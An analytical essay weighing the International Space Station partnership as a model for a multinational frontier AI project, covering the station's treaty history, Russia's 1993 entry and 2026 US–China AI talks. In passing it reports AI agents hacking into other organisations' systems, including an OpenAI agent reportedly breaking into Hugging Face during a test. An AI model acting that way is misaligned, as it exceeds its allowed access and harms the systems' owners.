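# How well the International Space Station fits as a model for an international frontier AI project

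## What is being compared, and why?

The International Space Station (ISS) is a crewed laboratory in low Earth orbit that the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments built and still run together. It began in the 1980s as an American programme that included US allies, and Russia joined in the 1990s, after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since proposed the station as a model for a hypothetical project in which several governments would jointly develop the most capable AI systems. The station is an obvious candidate because the United States led it, shared it with a former enemy and kept sharing it after relations with Russia worsened again. Whether the model would suit an AI project depends on why the ISS partnership worked.

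### The station and its Partners

NASA, the US space agency, was discussing a space station with foreign agencies years before it had approval to build one. Lyn Wigbels, one of its negotiators, told ASK Magazine, a NASA publication, that from about 1980 the agency and its Canadian, European and Japanese counterparts studied what a permanent station might be for, without any commitment to build it. On 25 January 1984, President Reagan directed NASA to build a permanently crewed station within a decade. He also invited other countries to take part, telling Congress, "We want our friends to help us meet these challenges" (NASA, *President Reagan's Statement on the International Space Station*).

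America's friends accepted, but the station took far longer than a decade. NASA's *40 Years Ago* recounts rising cost estimates and repeated redesigns. In July 1988 Reagan named the project Freedom, and in September the United States, Japan, Canada and nine members of the European Space Agency (ESA) signed a first Intergovernmental Agreement on building and using the station. That agreement took effect only in January 1992, and only between the United States and Japan, according to the preamble of its successor, the *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (1998, Dutch government text).

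By then the Soviet Union had its own station, Mir. It had launched the first module in 1986, and its crews had stayed in orbit for up to a year at a time. After 1991 Russia was short of money and could not be sure of keeping Mir going or building the planned Mir-2. In October 1993 the Freedom partners met in Paris to consider bringing Russia in, and their communiqué, ESA's *Joint statement on potential Russian involvement in the Space Station* (1993), referred to a "dramatically changed international situation". They issued a formal invitation on 6 December, and Russia accepted on 17 December.

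According to NASA's history, President Clinton made that invitation because he wanted Russia's long experience of running stations. But the White House's *Joint Statement of the Space Station Partnership* (1993) shows that the United States, Canada, Japan and nine European states issued the invitation together. By 1993 the United States had partners under a treaty, and they had to agree to Russia's joining too.

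Working out the terms took another four years. ESA's *Russia* (1994) reports that the governments welcomed Russia as a partner and opened talks on its role in March 1994. During the negotiations, the American and Russian space agencies practised working together, with seven American astronauts living aboard Mir between 1995 and 1998. On 29 January 1998 fifteen states signed a new Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA), which replaced the 1988 one and still sets out the partners' rights and duties.

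The station was in orbit and occupied before the IGA took effect. The agreement could enter into force only once Japan, Russia and the United States had all ratified it. Japan and the United States did so in November 1998. Russia followed on 27 March 2001, according to the Dutch government's table of ratifications. By then the first two modules, Zarya and Unity, had been in orbit for more than two years, and the first resident crew had arrived on 2 November 2000. The signatories had prepared for the delay by signing an interim deal on the same day as the IGA. The Dutch government lists this deal, which took effect at once, as the *Arrangement concerning application of the space station intergovernmental Agreement* (1998). Europe relied on it until June 2005. The United Kingdom signed the IGA but, according to the same table, never ratified it.

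The IGA has five Partners because the European governments act as one Partner. An "element" is a module or other piece of station hardware that one Partner provides.

| Partner | Main elements in the IGA's annex | IGA in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Infrastructure including a habitation module; laboratory modules; supply craft | 27 March 2001 |
| Russia | Service module and other infrastructure; research modules; craft to supply the station and raise its orbit | 27 March 2001 |
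| Japan | Experiment module; supply craft | 27 March 2001 |
| Canada | Robotic servicing equipment | 27 March 2001 |
| European governments | Pressurised laboratory; craft to supply the station and raise its orbit | 28 June 2005 |

Article 1 of the IGA places the Partners' joint work "under the lead role of the United States for overall management and coordination". NASA sets the overall safety requirements and is responsible for fitting the parts into a single working station, while each of the other Partners manages its own programme and its own elements. The joint management bodies aim for consensus. If the agencies cannot reach it, NASA has the final say as the biggest contributor, Wigbels told ASK Magazine. She quoted the Japanese negotiators as saying that somebody had to be able to decide because the station was "one big boat out there in space". A Partner that objects can appeal to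 a coordinating board and then to the heads of the agencies. Wigbels added that the Partners had almost always reached consensus.

*Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law* (Gantt, 2002) describes the station as a contractual venture between governments, with the United States as project manager because the Partners created no international body to do that job. Beneath the IGA are four memoranda, each between NASA and one other Partner, which means that much of the legal structure consists of bilateral agreements with the United States. Each Partner pays for its own elements and promises only to make its best efforts to obtain the money.

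### What a joint AI project would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Each system is built on a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference.

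Training is the expensive step. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimated that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or elementary calculations, would cost at least $100 million at the cloud prices of the time. A run of that size would use about five times as much computation as training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. If past growth continues, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

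Running a single copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it, so anyone who obtains the weights can skip the most expensive part of the work. Sastry and colleagues judged that, if a developer published its weights, a person with moderate expertise in machine learning could do this. A government that wanted to run many thousands of copies would still need a great many chips, but the weights themselves are easy to move. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage calls them "just a list of numbers" and concludes that keeping them safe from theft is the same task as keeping them secret. Unlike a station module, which can only be in one place at a time, a file of weights can be in five capitals at once, and each copy works as well as the original.

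Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines an international artificial general intelligence (AGI) project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. By AGI it means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The same two conditions work just as well for less capable frontier AI, so an internationalized AI project is one that develops frontier AI and that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. A country is not a sponsor just because its citizens buy access to an American model, and it has no oversight if it funds an American data centre without a say in what happens there. A treaty that only regulates private developers would not qualify either, because the governments would not be developing AI together.

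The station resembles a narrower case, in which one country, most plausibly the United States, builds a national project, takes the lead, and then opens the project to others. They might be allies, as in 1984, or they might include a rival, as in 1993, which today would be China. An argument for including allies such as Canada may not hold for China.

Even this narrower case differs from the station's history in two ways. First, the United States was behind Russia in long-duration spaceflight when it opened the project to Russia in 1993. Russia had a station in orbit and the United States did not, and the preamble of the IGA cites Russia's "unique experience" as a reason for including it. The station therefore offers no precedent for a country that opens its AI project while it is ahead overall. Second, Reagan could direct a government agency to build a station, whereas private companies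 develop today's leading AI systems. A government would need to take over some of that work, or pay for it, before it had a national project to share. Under Forethought's proposal, the member governments would hire one or more of the existing companies and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place.

Brundage wants an international project mainly because skill in AI safety and security is scattered across competing firms and countries, none of which feels able to slow down. A single project far ahead of the rest could take its time. Forethought compares an international project with one that the US government runs alone, and expects the international one to limit the power of any single country, have more legitimacy and make some formal sharing of the benefits more likely. The drawbacks it sees are that decisions would be slower, which might let competitors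 catch up, and that secrets would be harder to keep among more participants. Forethought supports the idea only tentatively.

### Who has made the comparison

So far, the ISS has come up mostly in passing as a model for an international AI project. Sastry and colleagues discussed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in a paper about control over computing power. They traced the idea to CERN itself, the ISS, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose seven members include the United States, China and Russia. All three projects, they observed, cost more than single universities and even some countries could afford, and all three brought geopolitical rivals together. Countries might share the cost of a large computing cluster in the same way. They also thought that rivals could build trust by raising their investments step by step, since a country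 that had put a great deal into the joint project would be less likely to be hiding another of the same size.

The grouping blurs an important difference. In the paper, countries pool their funds to build shared infrastructure, which the station's Partners largely avoided doing. Under Article 15 of the IGA, they bear their own costs and try to minimize payments between them, by barter if necessary. The station is therefore a set of connected national contributions, unlike a jointly financed computing cluster. The paper's only specific remark about the station is a footnote about NASA's cooperation there with Roscosmos, the Russian agency. That cooperation shows that rivals can share a large project, but it gives no reason to think they could share a frontier AI project.

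Brundage, who also co-wrote the paper, is briefer still. His lecture essay proposes a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies. He slightly prefers the CERN label to "Manhattan Project for AI", which refers to the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and mentions the ISS, ITER and the satellite organisation Intelsat as other interesting analogies. He does not say what lessons he would draw from the station. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), scholars looking for a historical model have often chosen the Manhattan Project or CERN, but Forethought prefers Intelsat.

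The economist Stephen Roach goes further in *From Russia With Love*, recommending the station as a model for scientific work between the United States and China, including AI, because its design made the United States and Russia dependent on each other.

The comparison can still be right even if it is loose. Its advocates have hardly used one argument in its favor, which is that the station's history has the same order of events as the AI case. A national decision came first, then allies joined, then a rival, and the founding country led throughout. Forethought's own plan follows a somewhat similar pattern. It begins with the United States and a small group of democracies, gives the United States 52% of the votes, and encourages China to join later, though not as a founder.

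### When a difference matters

A difference between the International Space Station and an AI project weakens the analogy only if the feature that AI lacks helped the station succeed. Most differences, such as the station's orbit and crew, don't meet this test. The same test applies to similarities. Both projects are expensive, but that supports the analogy only to the extent that the expense led governments to cooperate on the station.

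Success here means that governments joined, built the station, and stayed, even though it was expensive and late. Governments may join and stay for different reasons. A government can join for prestige or money and stay because leaving has become too awkward.

There is only one station, and nobody can rerun its history with a feature removed, so causal claims have to rest on weaker evidence: what the negotiators remember, which terms they insisted on, and how the partnership behaved under strain. Wigbels, for example, recalls two provisions as key steps towards concluding the agreements. The Partners would try to minimise payments to one another, and each could use its own rockets and spacecraft to reach the station. Both provisions let a government spend its money on its own industry. However, her account covers the talks with Canada, Europe and Japan, not those with Russia, and a rival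 may have different reasons for joining than allies did.

The station may still be a useful model where an AI project lacks one of its features, because something else may do the same job. For instance, if partners could not each own a physical part of the project, a technical lock that needs several keys might give them comparable control over it. So for each feature we need to know whether it helped the station, whether frontier AI has it, and whether anything could replace it.

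Five features look like serious candidates. One is the station's modest strategic value. It is a civil facility, and a government that shared it gave away little that its security or economy depended on. Another is that the hardware could be divided among the partners. Japan could build a laboratory and Canada a robotic arm, each at home, and the pieces would fit together in orbit.

A project can be divisible without each country controlling what it contributes. For example, ten countries could supply chips to a single data centre and leave one operator in charge of them all. On the station, by contrast, each Partner registers the elements it provides, keeps legal jurisdiction over them and, with few exceptions, owns them.

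Mutual dependence means each partner needs something from the others to keep the shared project working. In Roach's example, Russian thrusters move the station and American solar panels power it.

The remaining candidate is that nothing aboard the station could have let one Partner dominate the others, so no government had to worry about what its co-owners might do after a breakthrough. Forethought's plan has to guard against this. It would give the leaders of every founding member a kill switch for the project's data centres, in case the United States took full control of them once AGI existed.

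## Why did the United States bring Russia into the station, and do those reasons apply to AI?

The United States wanted Russia in the station partly for the station's sake. Russian experience promised a better station for less money, and in March 1993 the heads of the Russian Space Agency and of Energia, the leading Russian company in human spaceflight, wrote to NASA that a joint station could save "billions of dollars". The White House also had foreign policy in mind. Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, identify five American motives outside the programme itself:

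- Russian scientists and engineers would have civilian work. American intelligence had warned that dictatorships might hire Russian weapons experts.
- Russia's government and companies would gain a reason to obey the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to limit the spread of missiles, and other rules of that kind.
- The people who ran the two countries' aerospace industries would get to know one another, and the Russians might come to share Western values.
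- American money would help to steady the Russian economy and show support for President Boris Yeltsin and his reforms.
- Russia could keep its human spaceflight programme, one of the emblems of its great-power status.

The first Bush administration had already hoped to keep Russian engineers busy. Clinton's advisers added the broader political motives in early 1993, while looking for a dramatic offer for him to make at his first summit with Yeltsin, in Vancouver that April. Yeltsin's opponents in parliament were trying to remove him, and the summit was mainly about a $1.6 billion package of American aid. Leon Fuerth, Vice President Gore's national security adviser, who helped plan the invitation, later called the arrangement a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble".

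The Americans used the offer to change Russian behaviour before Russia joined. In 1992 a Russian trading company contracted to sell India's space agency two rocket engines and the technology to make more. The United States considered this a breach of the missile rules and imposed sanctions. Russia replied that it was not a party to those rules and that the engines would be hard to turn into weapons. In June 1993 the Russian prime minister postponed a visit to Washington after the Clinton administration made clear that nothing could proceed until the two sides settled the matter. Washington then threatened wider sanctions, which would have shut Russia out of the market for launching other countries' satellites.

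On 15 July Russia gave way and agreed to abide by the missile rules and withhold the technology, although it would still deliver the engines. The next day, NASA and the Russian Space Agency signed an agreement to study a larger Russian role in the station. In September the two governments signed a memorandum on missile exports, terms for Russia's entry into the launch market, and a joint human spaceflight programme, for which the United States would pay Russia $400 million. The station was therefore one part of a larger bargain, and nobody can say whether it would have been enough on its own to persuade Russia.

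The White House also had a domestic reason to bring in Russia, because the station was close to cancellation. Several of Clinton's advisers, including his budget director Leon Panetta, had urged him to drop it. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep it. A year later, with Russia in the project, the House voted to keep it by a margin of more than a hundred.

Logsdon and Millar credit the Russian partnership with this recovery. The partnership probably helped, but Clinton had also chosen a cheaper design at about the time of the first vote, and the lower cost may have won over some members by the following year. Some members of Congress who had supported the station also had doubts about the partnership. They worried about hidden costs, the state of the Russian economy and rewarding a former enemy at the expense of American jobs. Congressional leaders agreed to back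 the partnership only in late November 1993, after meeting with Clinton and Gore at the White House.

### How well the plan worked

NASA paid for Logsdon and Millar's assessment but left them free to reach their own conclusions. They collected papers from ten specialists in Russian affairs and American security policy and held a workshop in December 2000. One of the ten, Rose Gottemoeller, had helped develop the 1993 proposals while on the National Security Council staff. The published report quotes the specialists without naming them.

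Most of them thought that the partnership had made the Russian space industry more careful about missile exports. The Russian agency had set up an export control department, and most of its exporting facilities had trained export control staff. Hardly any of the station's main Russian contractors had been publicly implicated in serious violations, while companies without Western contracts had often sought business with countries that the United States feared were building missiles. This comparison suggests that Western contracts discouraged such deals, but the companies that won those contracts may have had less need for the business in the first place.

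One specialist called the effect on proliferation "hardly significant". The station could employ only a small part of Russia's rocket community, and the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and widely available. Another suspected that Russian officials and scientists had played up the danger of a brain drain to attract Western money. Even a participant who favoured cooperation warned that it would not make Russia give up its relationship with Iran, which was too lucrative. American support also risked sustaining an industry that could later serve the Russian military.

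The specialists disagreed more widely about relations between the two countries. Some thought the station had helped Russia's leaders resist nationalism. One expected its political effects to be negligible, and another thought that flattering Russia's image of itself as a great power only made its real weakness more humiliating. Logsdon and Millar concluded that the effects were significant inside the space sector and weaker further from it. The sector had come under civilian control and opened to the world market, but the station had not changed Russian politics much. Still, cooperation had outlasted the hope of a strategic partnership, which one specialist counted as a strength.

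The space writer James Oberg had been much harsher a year earlier. In a talk at Rice University, *The Russian Space Partnership* (1999), he listed six promises that NASA had made about Russia's involvement, from saving money to inspiring even bigger joint projects, and argued that it had broken every one. He said that just choosing an orbit Russian rockets could reach had cut each shuttle's cargo by a quarter, so NASA needed a third more flights to carry the same load.

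Oberg objected to the non-proliferation argument, saying the United States was paying the wrong people. Engineers who built crewed spacecraft knew nothing about designing missiles, so employing them did not stop missile designers from going abroad. He cited the Russian journalist Yevgeniya Albats, who had interviewed rocket engineers on their way to advise Iran for about $200 a month. He reasoned that pay this low meant there must have been plenty of them. Western money was also modernising launch facilities that a hostile Russia could one day use.

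When Oberg spoke, Russia's main module was about two years late and nobody had yet lived on the station. His fear that Russia's involvement might have doomed the project proved wrong when the first crew moved in a year later. His point about missile engineers is more accurate, although too sweeping. Energia and Khrunichev, two of the Russian companies with the most to gain from the station, also made missile parts or military spacecraft, so American money did reach firms that could have sold weapons technology, even if it missed many of the individual engineers.

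The United States got a useful concession on missile exports and a Russian space industry with closer Western ties, but little of the political transformation it had hoped for. This record offers no support for proposing a joint AI project mainly to improve relations with a rival.

### A weak Russia and a rising China

Nearly all of the American motives depended on Russia's weakness. Russian engineers needed work because their state had cut its orders, and Yeltsin needed money and foreign support to survive. None of this is true of China, the only rival that it would make sense to bring into an American AI project. China has its own leading AI companies. Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that when one of them, Moonshot AI, published the weights of its Kimi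 K3 model in July 2026, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close Chinese models had come to the American frontier. Xiao sees this closeness as a source of growing mistrust.

There are no idle Chinese AI researchers whom the United States needs to keep from harmful work, and it has no reason to prop up China's economy or government. Russia also brought experience that the United States lacked, as the 1998 agreement acknowledged. Chinese companies may have skills that American companies want, but an American company can often benefit from those skills without a partnership. Xiao notes that a Chinese model helped to contain an OpenAI agent that had reportedly broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. The model's developer, Z.ai, had released it openly.

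Trading access for restraint applies better to AI. Just as Russia gave up part of a sale to India, China might agree not to release models with dangerous abilities in return for something it wanted. In 1993, however, the United States had unusually strong leverage, because most commercial satellites were American or contained American technology, and Russia could not launch them without an American export licence. The nearest equivalent today is the supply of advanced chips, where the American government is moving the other way.

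On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the best chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, which he thought were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, access to American chips is still valuable to China. But a Chinese government determined to do without them may not concede much to get them.

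Ties between the two countries' experts would also be useful and would cost far less than a joint project. Researchers from China and the West already meet in unofficial forums, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety, although Xiao reports that direct contact has become harder. American officials worry that contact can pass on skills. They accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities. The Americans hoped that their engineers on the station would influence the Russians, but in a joint AI laboratory they would worry about what their researchers were teaching the Chinese.

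The remaining reason is status. Russia could accept American leadership of the station because the alternative was losing its place in human spaceflight. China, whose president has made clear that he wants to lead the world in AI, would have to give up an independent position to become a junior partner. Joining might appeal more to countries with no leading AI company, but their wish for a say in the project gives the United States no reason to offer them one.

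The station's history suggests that its openness to Russia did not extend to rivals in general. China has never been a Partner, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a new law specifically authorised it. Congress has kept renewing this ban, known as the Wolf Amendment, in NASA's annual funding laws. Later versions allow an exception if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no official whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

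The amendment came thirteen years after the Intergovernmental Agreement, so it cannot explain why the Partners never invited China in the 1990s. It also allows meetings and projects that involve several countries. But NASA retired the space shuttle that same year, 2011, and for the next nine years depended on Russian spacecraft to carry its astronauts, while the law restricted even ordinary contacts with the Chinese programme. China later built its own station, Tiangong.

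American worries about China and space technology predate the amendment. At Logsdon and Millar's workshop in 2000, one specialist said China's Shenzhou spacecraft was clearly an upgrade of Russia's Soyuz and wondered what else the two countries had shared unnoticed. Congress would presumably be more cautious about China in frontier AI than it was in civil spaceflight, because frontier AI also has military uses. However, the amendment is a spending condition, which is easier to remove than a treaty, and the Cold War had made cooperation with Moscow look just as unlikely a few years before 1993.

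### Money and votes

The station needed Congress to pay for it every year, but private companies build frontier AI, and they have found investors and customers on a scale that no space programme has. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned capital spending, much of it on data centres, rose 77% in a year. The AI developers' sales have grown too. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put that company's sales at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) gave a similar figure for OpenAI in September. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but even if the figures are very inaccurate, they are far larger than the $400 million that NASA promised Russia.

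Frontier AI therefore has no equivalent of the June 1993 vote, when a foreign partner could help to rescue a programme that was about to lose its funding. Ownership matters as much as money. Clinton could offer Russia a place in the station because it was a government programme, but an American president who wanted to offer China or Japan a place in OpenAI's next training run would first have to negotiate with OpenAI.

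The government can restrict the release of these companies' models, but that does not give it a national project to share. In 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Cost could still become a reason to find partners. If the largest training run does cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, Forethought doubts that a government could easily justify spending that much on a single project. Allies could then share the cost, and the case for doing so would be much like the case for the station.

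Forethought's reasoning suggests that sharing the cost would be more attractive in the circumstances where a joint project is less likely to happen. If American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, they would care about the price and might welcome contributions. But if they expect AI systems to start improving themselves very quickly, they would probably pay almost anything, alone if necessary. Forethought considers the first outlook more likely, yet it thinks an international project is more likely to come about under the second.

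### What might take their place

A government could have good reasons for a joint AI project that nobody had for the station in 1993. The most discussed is the fear of losing control of AI systems altogether. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have since signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to slow the automated development of AI.

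The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that this fear could bring the United States and China together even if they don't trust each other, because each government would only have to recognise the danger to itself. China's leaders want above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten that. The think tank suspects that these leaders worry less about their own companies than about an American one rushing out a new model under pressure from investors. If so, they would have a selfish interest in how the United States manages its laboratories.

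That seems a plausible reason to cooperate, but it supports common rules much better than a common project. The think tank proposes an emergency line, an agreed definition of a serious threat, a working group, open publication of safety research and a joint statement by the two presidents. None of these requires the two countries to build anything together. Publishing research on how to control AI might help the United States even if China published nothing in return, because it would make Chinese models safer too.

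Fear of losing control is a reason for a joint project only if neither country would slow down without being able to watch the other from inside the same laboratory. Bessent gave some support for this view in September when he said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not. If both governments think this way, a shared project might reassure them where a promise would not. But each would also have to be confident that the other had no second project elsewhere, and they would have to work side by side on the technology they most want to keep from each other.

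Legitimacy is a weaker motive for the country in the lead. Clinton valued the appearance of cooperation and hoped that the station would "serve as a model of nations coming together". Other governments would find an AI project with many members easier to accept than an American one. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the current American president has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He might take more notice of other countries if they could make it damaging for the United States to go ahead without them.

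Forethought points out that the countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment and components could threaten to withhold them, or to sell to China instead. Foreign governments could also forbid their citizens to work on American projects or close their markets to American AI. Foreign researchers might be unwilling to help build a system that left the United States wholly dominant, and some of the best American researchers might be more comfortable working for an international project than for their own government.

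In 1993 the United States gave Russian engineers work because it feared what they might do otherwise, whereas an AI project would want people because it needed their skills. Talent and chip supply are good reasons to include Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea. They are much weaker reasons to include China, since the United States is trying to keep its chips away from Chinese companies and to stop those companies from learning from its models. The remaining reasons for an AI project are closer to those for inviting allies to the station in the 1980s than to those for inviting Russia.

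The present administration might be unwilling to share much even with allies. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). But Forethought's plan would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States.

### The US–China talks of 2026

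The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. They held their previous official dialogue in May 2024, under President Biden, and two years later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start another. Its first session took place in September 2026 as part of the regular trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

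Later that month Xi paid a state visit to Washington. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account). The channel could help if, for example, an escaped American AI system broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that the September announcement left open what would count as an incident and who would answer the call.

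Bessent set out modest aims in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the governments would exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in charge, and that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

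Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance.

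Back in Washington, Trump said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards for "super intelligence", or SI, his preferred name for AI. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Both remarks fit his administration's policy so far, which is to discuss the dangers with China while trying to stay ahead of it. He and Xi still had tariffs to settle and were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

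In 1993, Russia accepted a place in the station eight months after the Vancouver summit. Six months after the Beijing summit of May 2026, the United States and China had a dialogue and a promised alert channel, but neither had publicly proposed developing AI jointly. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Trump's confidence in the American lead had made it easier for him to approve the talks, The Straits Times reported. But Chan thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and a joint project would require more of both governments than a treaty.

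## How much more is at stake in frontier AI than in the station?

Governments share a technology more readily when they have little to lose by it. As a laboratory, the finished station had little strategic value to its Partners. The rockets and spacecraft behind it were more sensitive, because some of the companies that built them also worked on missiles and military spacecraft. The prestige of having the station also mattered a great deal.

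### A laboratory with little military use

The US Air Force began work on a crewed station in the 1960s, but the government cancelled it in 1969, partly because uncrewed satellites could do its main job, reconnaissance, for less money. According to Petras, in *Military use of the International Space Station*, the Defense Department looked at the idea again in 1983 and found no mission that only a crewed station could perform. The department also opposed NASA's civil station, fearing it would take money from the space shuttle.

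In his 1988 thesis *Military Use of the International Space Station*, Spradling, an Air Force student at McGill University, explained why the station had so little military use. Its planned orbit never went further than 28.5 degrees from the equator, so the crew would see no part of the Soviet Union and only the southern quarter of China. The station would also be a poor depot for military satellites, most of which passed over the poles. Spradling quoted an estimate that delivering one ton of supplies to such a satellite would require launching about 20 tons if sent directly from the ground, but about 1,200 tons if sent through the station.

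The station also followed a predictable path and could not manoeuvre to look at a particular target as a spy satellite could. An Air Force study estimated that making it secure enough for secret work would cost $1 billion. The other drawbacks remain, but the argument about the orbit is much weaker because the Partners chose a different one to suit Russian rockets, and the station now passes over far more of the northern hemisphere.

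### Sensitive technology and prestige

The rockets that launched satellites, however, could also serve as long-range missiles, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out. The United States wanted Russia in the station partnership partly because of Russia's missile exports.

The Partners could protect this technology because they did not have to hand it over to share the station. Under Article 19 of the IGA, they normally place no restrictions on the data they exchange to fit their parts together and operate them safely. A Partner can mark detailed design or manufacturing data as export-controlled, and the recipient may then use it only for the station. Partners exchange classified data only if both sides agree. Japan could therefore attach a laboratory to the station without learning how to build an American rocket engine.

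An AI project could not separate the product from the technology so neatly. A partner that received a model's weights would have the product, with all the abilities it gained in training, and could adapt it to other purposes. The developers could still keep their training methods and data secret, but the partner would already have the model they were used to produce.

Prestige was the easiest of the three to share. In the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 257* (1987), the Reagan administration told its negotiators to promote recognition of the station as "a national achievement of the United States". The Europeans wanted recognition too, and would take part only if they had equal status in running the station. These aims clashed over management, but Europe could take pride in its laboratory without making the American one less impressive. Leading in AI also brings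 prestige, but a country that falls behind risks losing more than that.

### The argument over "peaceful purposes"

Military use nearly wrecked the negotiations with the allies, even though the military could do little with the station. NASA had never promised to keep the military out. In March 1984 its administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the Secretary of State that the station would be open to any paying customer, including the Defense Department, for peaceful purposes. But NASA officials repeatedly told Congress that the department was not interested, and the allied governments presented the station to their citizens as a civil project.

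In December 1986 the Pentagon changed its mind about the station. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’* reported that the Pentagon might want it for research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a largely space-based defence against missiles. An unnamed official argued that defence or intelligence agencies might well find a use for the station during the 30 years or more it would operate. According to Spradling, the Pentagon also feared that NASA was about to give the allies too much influence over how the station would operate.

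The White House directive of February 1987 supported the Pentagon. Under it, the allies would have to accept that the United States could use its own elements and Canada's robotic equipment for national security "without their consent or necessarily their review". The drafts the Americans sent out went further. If the United States thought its security or foreign policy was at stake, it could have vetoed what an ally did in the ally's own laboratory, while the allies would have had no veto over the American laboratory.

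In public, the State Department was more reassuring, announcing that the partners had "confirmed that the space station will be developed and used for peaceful purposes". But a source close to the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans still wanted to keep their options open for their own elements of the station (*Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space*).

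None of the allies insisted on a complete ban on military activity. Even Japan, the most sensitive about such activity in space, had indicated that it might accept a small amount. The allies wanted a say in the decision, and ESA proposed that a joint management body judge each case. The Pentagon would not let as many as 14 other countries review its activities. In April, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that the United States must be "prepared to go forward alone if the price of cooperation is too high", according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

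NASA, fearing for the programme, forced a decision that month, and the Pentagon compromised because Reagan seemed likely to side with NASA. The compromise changed the presentation of the American claim to national security use more than its substance. The claim moved out of the main text, first into a proposed side document and eventually into letters that the United States exchanged with each partner. In its letters, the United States asserted a right to use its own elements for national security, as long as the use was peaceful and lawful. The partners confirmed in their replies that they understood the agreement in the same way.

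Article 1 of the 1998 agreement still dedicates the station to "peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law", and Article 14 applies the same condition to later additions. Neither article defines "peaceful". The United States has long taken the word to mean "non-aggressive", which allows a good deal of military activity, while others take it to mean "non-military".

Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*, explains that the negotiators could not agree on what "peaceful" meant, so Article 9(3)(b) lets the Partner that provides an element decide whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. But no Partner can use this right to stop another from drawing on the station's common resources, such as electricity. Japan could refuse to host an American military experiment in its own laboratory, but it could not stop the Americans from running it in theirs.

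### Why a loose rule was good enough

Letting each government judge its own conduct usually does little to restrain it. The station's Partners could tolerate this rule because their safety did not depend on it. An American military experiment might have embarrassed the Japanese government, but it would not have endangered Japan or given the United States much that it could not get elsewhere. When the Defense Department sent Congress a list of 13 possible station experiments in March 1988, Spradling found that eight were virtually identical to ones already approved for the shuttle.

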